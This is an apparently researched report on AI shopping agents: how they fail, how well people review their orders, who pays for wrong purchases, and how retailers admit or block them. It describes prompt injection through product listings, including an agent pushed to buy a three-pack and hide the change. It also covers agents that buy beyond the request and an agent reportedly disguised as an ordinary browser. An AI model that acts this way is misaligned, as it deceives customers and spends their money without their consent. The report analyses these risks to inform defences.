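Walmart's checkout should prevent some of these tricks. Walmart charges the card itself, so a marketplace seller probably can't send an agent a second bill. Overcharging is harder for an agent to detect in shops with weaker controls. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a genuine seller that delivers the goods but charges 30% more than its list price. The seller passes identity checks, so the agent has to compare the amount charged with the list price.

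### Text that gives an agent false instructions

A language model receives the customer's request and the seller's product description as text, and it can mistake part of the description for an instruction. Someone who controls a listing or can post a review can exploit this by including instructions meant for the agent, which a person may never notice. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

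*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public competition, describes a case in which a customer wanted a single pack of coffee, but false information on the product page pushed the agent to buy a three-pack and hide the change. In at least one attempt, the agent ignored the false information and followed the customer's request.

Text that isn't written as an instruction can also mislead an agent. In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive passages spread across search results and product pages steered an agent toward products that cost two to three times as much. In one run, it paid $49.99 after seeing an option for $13.71.

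Better models resist these attacks more often. In the Magentic market, GPT-4o often sent all its payments to a dishonest business that had put false instructions in its description, but the same tactic had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts but sometimes followed the most forceful ones. Agent makers also run separate programs that check each action, as Anthropic does with Duet and Meta with Muse. These programs have a good chance of blocking a strange action, such as sending the customer's address to an unknown website. An unwanted three-pack of coffee is harder to catch because many customers do want one.

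A structured connection such as the Gateway prevents some attacks. The agent doesn't encounter text hidden in a page's layout, and it connects directly to Walmart's server, so it can't end up on a fake shop during the purchase. Walmart could also screen sellers' descriptions before sending them, though it is unclear whether it does.

Product descriptions still contain the seller's words, even in structured data. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examined Google's AP2, the protocol for signed purchase authorizations, and found that this text could push a seller's product to the top of the agent's ranking while all the signatures remained valid. Structured data doesn't remove ordinary biases either. When Allouah and colleagues replaced their web page with a structured list, position and the "Overall Pick" label still had large effects.

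The false instructions may also come from outside the store. A personal agent that reads its owner's email could find them in a message and then place an order through the Gateway. Walmart would have little reason to suspect anything, because it would receive a normal request from an approved agent.

### Acting outside the request

AI shopping agents may buy more than the customer asked for. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) gave 100 shopping tasks to each of eight agents built on models that anyone can download. Depending on the agent, the final cart was exactly right in 30% to 57% of tasks. The Qwen3.5-35B agent reached the shopper's goal most often, in 66% of tasks, but its cart was exactly right in only 49%, apparently because it added items nobody had requested.

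An agent can also buy a suitable product when the customer would have preferred to be asked first. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) studied when people want an agent to buy and when they want it to ask. The researchers wrote 270 scenarios about clothes and hotel bookings, starting with a favorable one in which the product suited the shopper, had clear information and could be returned. Then they changed details, such as making the sale final. Fifteen people imagined being the shopper and decided whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy. The researchers compared these answers with the decisions of sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

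The models almost never exceeded a stated price limit, buying in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above it. But below the limit, price hardly affected their decisions unless their instructions urged caution, and they were about as likely to buy at 90% of the limit as at 12%. They also bought in 89% of cases where they had information that the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. So a customer who sets a high spending limit to avoid interruptions can't count on the agent to be thrifty below it.

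People were much more cautious. Even in the favorable scenario, 37 of their 63 answers were against buying without asking. They also disagreed a lot, so no single rule would suit every customer.

A second model can correct some of this overreach. Shimizu and colleagues had a cheaper model check whether the product information settled the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper. This check stopped every purchase based on weak information. When the agents had the most freedom, it required 181 questions, while confirming every purchase would have required 657. The researchers tested the check only on their own scenarios, where missing information was easier to spot than it would be in a real shop.

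### What approvals, limits and hidden card numbers would stop

The table applies Walmart's main protections to one example of each failure. The prices are invented.

| Failure | Example | Approval of every order | $50 spending limit | Hidden card number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the request | Decaf instead of regular coffee, $15 | Stops it if the customer reads the product name | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
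| Choosing a worse product | A $30 kettle when a better one costs $25 | Seldom stops it, because the customer may not see the other kettle | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Being swayed by a listing or seller | Three bags of coffee for $42 instead of one | Stops it if the request shows the quantity and the customer notices | Doesn't stop it, but would flag a larger order | Doesn't stop it, but keeps the number from a dishonest seller |
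| Acting outside the request | A $30 grinder added to $15 of coffee | Stops it if the customer notices the extra item | Doesn't stop it, because the total is $45 | Doesn't stop it |

A $50 limit doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong $30 item, though it caps how much a customer can lose to a single unnoticed mistake. Approval can catch all four failures, but it works poorly when the agent picks a worse product, because the customer doesn't see the better one. An agent could help by including the best option it rejected in the approval request. In the $140 test, a request that showed both products with their quality scores would have made Sonnet 5's mistake obvious.

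### How carefully people check

Most of the evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from programming and other computer work, not shopping. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Those who missed a hidden defect were often highly confident. Many had checked the work, but in general ways that couldn't reveal the problem. Similarly, a shopper might check that the total looks reasonable but not check the package size.

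Showing people more detail doesn't necessarily help them catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people supervising an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps, and they found errors faster with a redesigned display. This suggests that an approval request for a grocery order should be short and highlight anything unusual.

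Frequent approval requests can also lead people to stop checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with coding agents and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had blanket approval to act, which some users grant because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often approval prevented one.

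Approval may still work better than rules people write in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. Shimizu and colleagues cite it as evidence that user-written rules did worse than approving each action. A spending limit is also a rule set in advance, so this modestly supports Walmart's default. But people who stay alert for 18 actions may be less careful after approving many routine orders.

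Groceries are easier to judge than code, and almost anyone can see that 48 rolls of paper towels is too many. But few people will check a $15 order as closely as a programmer checks software, so it is hard to predict from these studies how many bad orders Walmart's customers would catch.

Companies could measure this themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for people who spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and planting known errors to see whether people notice. Meta or Walmart could occasionally show a cart with an item the customer never requested, and cancel the order if the customer approved it. This might irritate customers, especially if it delayed their groceries, so tracking review times would probably be easier to start with.

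## Who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing

Some wrong orders will get past the customer's approval, or never need it, and turn up at the door. Deciding who is responsible for one of them involves four separate questions:

1. Is the purchase binding, so that the customer owes Walmart the price?
2. Can the customer send the item back?
3. Can the customer dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card?
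4. Can the customer make the agent's maker pay?

The answers can differ for the same order. If an agent buys puppy food for a 12-year-old dog, the purchase is probably binding, but the customer can probably return the bag. The bank would have good reason to reject a dispute over the charge. The agent's maker might in theory owe the customer something, but few people would sue over such a small amount.

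### Returning the item

Walmart's public answer is mostly about returns. EconoTimes reported that customers can use Walmart's returns process if an agent "does not act as intended". This seems to be the ordinary process, not a special guarantee for agent orders.

An ordinary return doesn't require anyone to prove whose fault the order was. A customer who sends back an unopened pack of batteries should get the same refund whether the agent misread the request or the customer changed their mind. But if Walmart wouldn't take back an item that a person ordered, it presumably won't take it back when an agent placed the order.

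Marketplace orders may be harder to return. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a Walmart clause called "Marketplace Returns to Retailer Only," which suggests that the outside seller handles these returns. An agent that picks an unfamiliar seller to save $2 on a lamp could therefore make the lamp harder for the customer to return.

In March 2026, Target took a position similar to the one in Walmart's agent terms. TechSpot reported that Target's terms treat an authorized agent's purchases as the customer's own and make customers responsible for reviewing its actions, but a spokesperson said products bought through Gemini would still qualify for returns. Target also does not guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend", according to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*. Both retailers will take back many wrong items without accepting blame for the agent's choice.

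### Whether the purchase is binding

Walmart's general terms of use choose Delaware law, according to ConductAtlas. Delaware, like nearly every other state, has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model law from the early days of online shopping. Delaware's version defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, so an agent's order can bind a customer who was asleep when the agent placed it. A person and a program can also form a contract, so the law also covers a customer who approves an order in Muse.

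The order must still be attributable to the customer. Under the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", and Walmart can prove that in any way, including by showing that its security works. A secure sign-in is good evidence that the order came from the customer's linked agent, but it isn't evidence that the customer wanted decaf. A court would probably still treat the order as the customer's, because the customer linked the agent so that it could place orders.

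The Act's rule for errors fits agents badly. For example, if a person types "22" instead of "2" on a shop's website and the site offers no chance to catch the mistake, they can escape the order by promptly telling the shop, following its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

The rule covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Misreading a clear request is Muse's error, while mistyping a request to Muse is the customer's error but occurs while dealing with Muse, not Walmart's system. By default, Walmart also asks for approval, which gives the customer a chance to correct the order. A customer who set a spending limit to skip approvals could argue that they had no such chance, and Walmart would answer that they gave it up.

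Outside that rule, the ordinary law of mistake applies. One party's mistake is usually a weak reason to cancel a contract unless the other party knew about it or should have. On that basis, a customer might be able to cancel an agent's order for 400 light bulbs to a small apartment, but not an order for the wrong coffee.

### Disputing a credit card charge

A customer can complain to the bank that they didn't authorize a purchase or that they didn't get what they agreed to buy. Different rules cover these two complaints, and an agent's mistake often fits neither.

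The rules for credit cards are in Regulation Z, which puts the Truth in Lending Act into practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes them with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use of the card is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder made it, that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit. All three conditions have to hold. The most the cardholder can then owe is

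min($50, value obtained before the cardholder notifies the bank).

If a thief uses a card before the cardholder reports it, the cardholder owes at most $50, or the amount the thief spent if that is less. For an online order placed with only the card's details, the cardholder owes nothing, according to an official comment. Whether the purchase was unauthorized therefore matters more than the $50 cap.

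Another official comment makes that hard to show when an agent overspends. If a cardholder gives a family member or coworker a card to use, the cardholder is liable even when that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card. If a father lends his daughter a card to buy a $20 pizza and she also buys $90 shoes, he owes for both. A bank could argue that this rule also covers agents, citing Walmart's own comparison with an added cardholder. Deleting the profile would not end the cardholder's liability under that rule, because it notifies Walmart but not the bank.

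A bank that wants to hold the customer liable has to investigate reasonably. It can compare the purchase with earlier ones and check where the goods went. But the wrong box of diapers, delivered to the usual address of a family that buys diapers every month, would look normal. Under the U.S. Code, the bank does have the burden of proof if it sues for the money.

The other complaint, that the customer didn't get what was agreed, is a type of billing error. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018) lists charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed as billing errors. According to the CFPB, the customer generally has 60 days from the statement to report the error in writing and doesn't have to complain to the shop first.

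This works well if the agent orders 12 rolls of paper towels and Walmart sends six, but badly if the agent orders six by mistake, because Walmart then delivers what it agreed to. Refusing the delivery may not help either, since a buyer needs a valid reason to reject goods that match the order.

Some customers will still dispute a charge because they dislike what the agent chose. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that these customers have an incentive to describe their complaint as a problem with acceptance or delivery. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and merchants with too many disputes risk penalties from their payment companies. Walmart therefore has its own reason to make returns easy.

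Regulation Z also lets a cardholder withhold payment over a dispute that the shop won't settle. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle it, and can withhold only what is still unpaid. Generally, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. A customer with a $50 spending limit per order therefore can't use this right for purchases the agent made without asking, though billing errors have no such minimum.

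### Why debit cards give less protection

Regulation E covers debit cards. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts "without actual authority" and that brings the customer no benefit (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). This looks more generous to customers than the credit card rule because it doesn't mention apparent authority. But according to the law firm Goodwin, when a customer gives an agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorized, even those the customer never intended.

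It is debatable whether setting up an Agent Profile counts as giving anyone credentials in this sense. The agent has no card number and probably no password, only permission to request orders from Walmart. A customer could argue that they gave the card to Walmart and gave the agent no means of access to the bank account. The bank could reply that permission to make Walmart charge the card is itself a means of access. The bank's argument seems somewhat better, since the customer set up the link so that the agent could spend money.

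When a debit transaction really is unauthorized, the customer's liability depends on how quickly they report it, as Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50, while a slower report can raise that limit to $500. Anyone who leaves unauthorized charges unreported for more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement risks unlimited liability for later ones.

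NAFCU, a trade group for credit unions, pointed out that Regulation E also has no equivalent of the credit card rule for goods that never arrive. A debit card customer would have to rely on Walmart or on the card network's dispute rules, and the money would already be gone from their account. A credit card is therefore safer to keep on file for an agent.

### New rules and guidance in 2026

Regulators have said little about AI agents. Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on them as of November. It also noted that Regulation E doesn't settle whether an agent counts as a person with authority to move money. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, and warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. His conference remarks aren't binding, but they suggest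 that the Commission would apply existing law.

The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, published a paper on possible gaps in both payment laws, including what happens when the customer doesn't directly authorize a transaction at the point of sale. It did not call for immediate regulation either.

According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users buy through agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Mastercard tells merchants to test whether their systems reject purchases outside the scope the customer set. Companies that ignore network rules can face fines, but following the rules doesn't protect an agent's maker from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

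### Making the agent's maker pay

Goodwin considers disputes between a user and the agent's provider the least settled part of the law. No payment statute resolves them, so a court would apply general contract and agency principles to the facts, such as what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the traveler gave, but the connection leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, even though nobody said so. A Walmart customer could make the same argument if an agent ordered ink for a printer despite having information that the customer didn't own it. But nobody can list every condition in advance, and an agent's maker will say it never promised perfect judgment.

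The agent maker's terms could matter more than these arguments. It is unclear how much liability Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google accepts for a mistaken purchase. Consumer software terms usually limit what a company owes, often to a small fixed amount or the fees the user has paid. If the limit were only the fees paid, a free Muse user could recover nothing. Link's purchase protection probably wouldn't cover a Walmart order either.

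Walmart is in a better position than the customer to recover money from an agent's maker. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to move the risk of authorization disputes to the agent platform, while small ones seldom have the bargaining power. Walmart's *Terms and Conditions* for its general developer services already make developers liable for what their users do. Those terms may not govern the Gateway, but Walmart could easily put a similar clause in its contracts with agent makers. Customers wouldn't be parties to those contracts, so the clause would help them only by making Walmart more willing to give refunds.

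According to ConductAtlas, Walmart's terms of use require individual arbitration for most disputes and rule out class actions, though new users can opt out in writing within 30 days. This makes it hard for customers to combine thousands of $30 claims into one case.

### Does authorizing the agent authorize the purchase?

Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, described a "new refund trap" in which a customer lets an AI act and the bank then holds the customer responsible for what it buys, Huxiu reported. The argument for holding the customer responsible goes roughly like this:

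1. The customer gave the agent authority to buy at Walmart.
2. The agent used that authority to place this order.
3. A purchase under someone's authority counts as authorized even if it breaks their instructions.
4. A customer has to bear the cost of an authorized purchase.
5. Therefore, the customer has to bear the cost of the wrong item.

Premise 1 is strong for orders below the spending limit and weak for those above it. A customer who asks for medium roast hasn't given the agent actual authority to buy dark roast, but the agent may still have apparent authority, which depends on what the customer's behavior would lead a reasonable shop to believe. Walmart can't see an instruction the customer typed in Muse, so it can reasonably believe the agent is allowed to buy dark roast. It couldn't reasonably believe the same about an order above the spending limit, because it enforces that limit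 itself.

Premise 2 can be false even when the order comes from the right Agent Profile, because the profile identifies the agent that placed the order but not the person directing it. Someone might have stolen the customer's phone or broken into their Muse account.

Premise 3 comes from a rule about lending a card to a person, but Muse isn't a person and the customer never gave it a card. This objection could hurt the customer's case, because if Muse is only a tool, the customer arguably made the purchase personally, just as someone who clicks the wrong button does. The reasons for the rule also apply fairly well to agents. A bank can't know what a cardholder privately told a helper, whether human or software, and the cardholder chose the helper and can dismiss it. Premise 3 will probably hold in most disputes between customers and banks, but it is less convincing when Walmart uses it, since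 Walmart knows some of the customer's instructions.

Premise 4 is false as a general rule. A customer who authorized a purchase can still return it, refuse it if it arrives broken, or claim against a seller who misdescribed it. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the customer usually can't get the money back by calling the charge unauthorized.

### Five wrong orders, and one that can't go back

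The table applies these rules to six invented orders. In each, Walmart charges the customer's card first, so the customer is out of pocket until someone refunds the money. The answers are predictions from general rules, and a court could disagree.

| Order | Binding? | Can it go back? | Can the customer dispute the charge? | Would the agent's maker owe anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size: $38 of size 3 diapers instead of size 4, with a $50 limit | Yes | Yes, if unopened | Probably not | Possibly, but it's a small claim |
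| Above the limit: $140 of toys, with a $100 limit and no approval | Doubtful | Usually | Possibly | Possibly |
| Vague request: a $95 blender for "get me a good blender" | Yes | Usually | No | Probably not |
| Misleading listing: a marketplace 6-pack of filters sold as a 12-pack | Yes, but the seller broke the deal | Yes, perhaps only to the seller | Yes, on a credit card | Probably not |
| Hijacked agent: a thief orders $300 headphones to another address | Probably not | No, the thief has them | Yes | Possibly, if its security was poor |
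| No returns: a $35 birthday cake with the wrong name | Yes | No | Probably not | Possibly, but it's a small claim |

With the diapers, Walmart refunds the family and pays to handle the return. If the family opens the box before noticing the mistake, they probably bear the loss. A clear request for size 4 in the Muse conversation would be good evidence against Meta, but a $38 claim wouldn't cover much legal work. If the agent ordered size 4 and Walmart packed size 3, Walmart would be at fault, and the family could also report a billing error.

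The $140 order is the customer's best case against Walmart. Walmart offered the limit, stored it and failed to apply it, so it can hardly claim that it believed the agent had permission. The customer may also have an argument under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which sometimes lets a party escape an order if it followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors and the other party didn't. The customer has a weaker claim against the bank because the bank never knew about the limit. Walmart should refund the money, and could try to recover it from the agent's maker if the agent had falsely reported the customer's approval. If the customer tapped "yes" without reading, however, the order binds them like any other.

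A customer who asks for "a good blender" gives the agent wide discretion. If the customer dislikes the color or later finds a better model, the purchase was still authorized, and a return is the only realistic remedy. The customer would have a stronger claim against the agent's maker if the blender needed a 240-volt supply that an American kitchen doesn't have, because the request obviously implies a blender that works in the customer's kitchen.

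The agent ordered 12 water filters and the seller sent six, so the agent did nothing wrong, and the customer has the same complaint as someone who had read the listing personally. The seller should bear the loss, though the bank or Walmart may refund the customer first and then take the money from the seller. Prompt injection is harder to complain about if the rest of the listing is accurate, because the customer gets exactly what it described. They could still try to show that the seller had deceived the agent.

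The thief with the headphones had no authority, and the customer got no benefit. On a credit card, the customer should lose nothing, or at most $50. Debit card transfers that a thief makes with stolen login details are also unauthorized, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021). After the bank refunds the customer, the loss often falls on the merchant. Walmart could try to recover it from the agent's maker if weak security let the thief in.

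Deciding who pays is harder when nobody steals the account but a malicious email tricks the agent into ordering the headphones. The bank could compare the agent to a coworker who had permission to use the card and fell for a scam, which would leave the customer liable. But under an official comment on Regulation Z, a transaction is unauthorized if a person initiated it through fraud, and the email's sender arguably did that. The customer's case is much stronger if the headphones went to the sender. If they came to the customer's house, the bank can argue that the customer benefited, and returning them would be easier than disputing the charge.

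The cake is cheap but leaves the customer with the fewest options. The bakery made what the agent ordered, so there is no billing error, and it can't resell a cake that says "Happy Birthday Brian". The customer probably bears the loss unless Walmart or the agent's maker refunds it as a courtesy. Goodwin advises companies to show customers the refund policy before an agent completes a purchase. Walmart could go further and require the customer's approval for custom and final-sale items, whatever the price.

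## Which agents retailers let in: Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon

A retailer that keeps AI agents out avoids disputes over who pays for their mistakes, but it gives up the sales they could bring. Three large American retailers have different policies. Walmart admits agents it has approved, through the Gateway. Home Depot is willing to admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. Amazon refuses outside agents that don't have its permission.

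Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, Home Depot was discussing terms for it with Meta in October, and by late November Muse was shopping at Walmart.

Few retailers seem to refuse agents outright. Huxiu cited a Boston Consulting Group survey of retailers and brands in which 42% were preparing to let qualifying agents find their products, 32% would accept only agents they had picked, and 6% blocked agents. Some of the 42% may let agents find products but not pay for them. Several travel booking sites have blocked agents completely, according to Сизов.

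### Walmart's agent terms

Sunil reported that the agent terms forbid an agent to go beyond what the shopper intends, change the payment method, or access information it doesn't need for the task. Breaking these rules is Walmart's stated reason for blocking an agent. EconoTimes wrote that Walmart "may" block violators, while Rijo and Sunil wrote that it will, so it is unclear how much discretion Walmart has kept.

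Walmart can enforce two of the rules through the Gateway's design, by providing no tool for changing a card and by returning only the data a task requires. These limits don't apply to a browser agent, so on the website Walmart relies more on the agent to follow the rules.

The rule about the shopper's intentions is much harder to enforce because Walmart doesn't see the customer's conversation with the agent. It would have to infer most violations from complaints and returns. Walmart would probably act on patterns, such as an agent repeatedly splitting orders to stay under spending limits. If it enforced the rule literally, even buying decaf instead of regular coffee would be a violation, and it would end up blocking every agent.

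Blocking a popular agent would also affect customers whose orders had been fine. If Walmart blocked Muse over one fault, everyone who used Muse for groceries would have to shop another way. Suspending a single Agent Profile would be less disruptive when the problem involves only one account. It is unclear whether Walmart warns an agent's maker before a block, or whether the maker can appeal.

Using a browser doesn't seem to be enough to get an agent blocked. The terms also apply on Walmart's websites, which suggests that a browser agent can comply with them.

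### Home Depot's two conditions

Angie Brown, Home Depot's chief information officer, said the company would admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, PYMNTS reported on 29 October. Home Depot was also in talks with Meta about how Muse should do this, so they apparently hadn't agreed on a method yet.

If Home Depot has confirmed that an agent is Muse, it can set rules for Muse and complain to Meta when something goes wrong. If it also knows who the customer is, it can link a lumber order to a contractor's account, with the contractor's delivery address and any discounts.

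Browsing is a harder case because people can compare drills on a shop's website without signing in, and may want an agent to do the same. If Home Depot required the customer's identity even for a price check, it would learn more about people who shop through agents than about those who visit the website themselves. It would make more sense to require the agent's identity at the start and the customer's only when the agent places an order or needs account details. PYMNTS's summary of Brown's statement doesn't make clear which approach Home Depot intends.

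### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Perplexity released its Comet browser. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claims that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In 2025, Amazon changed its policies to bar agents from imitating people or evading captchas, the puzzles websites use to detect bots. According to EMARKETER's *Walmart inks partnership with OpenAI to sell products through ChatGPT*, Amazon also reserved the right to limit any agent's access at its discretion.

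On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of covertly using Comet's agent in Amazon's store. They demanded that it stop and that it identify its agents. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Customers had let Comet into their own accounts, so the dispute was about whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission too.

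An earlier case supports Amazon's position. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, involved a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had shared their passwords, and that the company's use of the site after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized.

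On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out while the case continued. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She thought Amazon had strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also spent far more than $5,000 detecting and blocking Comet. The order never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

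At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a wire report on Stockopedia.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Judge Milan Smith's reasoning for the three-judge panel was roughly this:

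1. The hacking law applies to a person or company that accesses a computer, and "access" means entering the computer system.
2. Comet's agent is a tool, so the agent itself can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. Perplexity is a company, so it could be. But its servers don't contact Amazon's. They receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions.
4. The user's own browser requests the pages from Amazon. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the agent's help.

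Step 3 is the most open to challenge. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers decide what the agent does next, so its actions belong to Perplexity even if the clicks happen on a customer's laptop. Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Neither argument is very good, since Safari doesn't choose what to buy, and a company that directs an agent hasn't obviously entered Amazon's servers itself. Smith left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the agent closely enough to count as entering them.

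Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had mainly discussed whether it had permission. He also relied on a rule that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The hacking law is mainly a criminal law, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary Comet users to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in. Congress probably didn't mean to criminalize having a browser order paper towels from your own account.

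The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that Comet "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". Smith thought this harm was abstract, and doubted that customers who had chosen to use the agent would blame Amazon much for it. Amazon's expert gave examples of security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

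The narrow ruling doesn't give agents a right to access any online store, and Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. He also didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for its agent's actions.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

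The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. If that statement is that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, Amazon may be trying to supply the different facts that Smith left room for. It is unclear whether the district court has ruled on the new complaint. As of late September, no injunction barred Comet from Amazon's store.

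### How Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday, 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted as customers.

According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also said Muse copied account data and apparently stored customers' login details. Meta wrote at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage. These claims about logins can both be true, since Meta could be storing a password that the language model never sees. Amazon might still reasonably dislike another company having the password.

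The August ruling may protect Muse less than it protects Comet. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ruling's effect as limited to agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Muse's browser requests Amazon's pages from a virtual machine that Meta provides, so Amazon could argue that Meta is the one accessing its store. Meta would answer that the customer directs the virtual machine, much as a person directs a rented computer. No court appears to have decided this question.

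In its message, Amazon instead relied on its contract with customers. This is simpler because Amazon can refuse service under its terms without having to prove hacking. Suing Meta for breach of contract would be harder. Amazon would have to show that Meta had also accepted the terms, or find another claim, such as that Meta encouraged customers to break them.

In mid-November, Huxiu still described Muse as shut out of Amazon. Neil Saunders, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, thought Amazon might let outside agents in if they came to influence a large share of purchases.

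### Google, OpenAI and Amazon's own agents

Amazon also restricts software from Google and OpenAI, though these blocks mostly stop it from reading Amazon's pages. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had acted against crawlers (programs that automatically collect web pages), including ones tied to Meta, Google and Perplexity. In November 2025, Amazon also blocked two from OpenAI. One of these, ChatGPT-User, fetches live information to answer a user's question, so blocking it makes it harder for ChatGPT to check the current price of a blender on Amazon.

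Amazon made the November change in its robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that bots should avoid. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that a bot can ignore it. Muse's users, by contrast, saw a message in the store itself.

On 27 February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a strategic partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. It is unclear whether Amazon has lifted its blocks on OpenAI's crawlers, but the partnership suggests that Amazon is willing to work with an outside AI company when it can negotiate the terms.

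Amazon wants customers to use its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which it launched on 13 May 2026 to replace its earlier shopping chatbot, Rufus. Customers don't need a Prime membership or an Echo speaker to use it, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that the new assistant answers from the ordinary search bar by default, whereas people had to click an icon to use Rufus. Alexa for Shopping can compare products, track prices and reorder household goods, much as Muse could if Amazon let it in.

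Amazon also has a feature, Buy for Me, that buys products from other companies' websites for customers using Amazon's app. By the standard Amazon applies to Meta, Buy for Me should identify itself to those shops and exclude any that object. If it does, Amazon's position is consistent, though it also benefits Amazon.

### The arguments for refusing and admitting agents

Amazon mainly argues that a business should be able to choose who sells on its behalf. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said such services "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", Constantin reported. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines.

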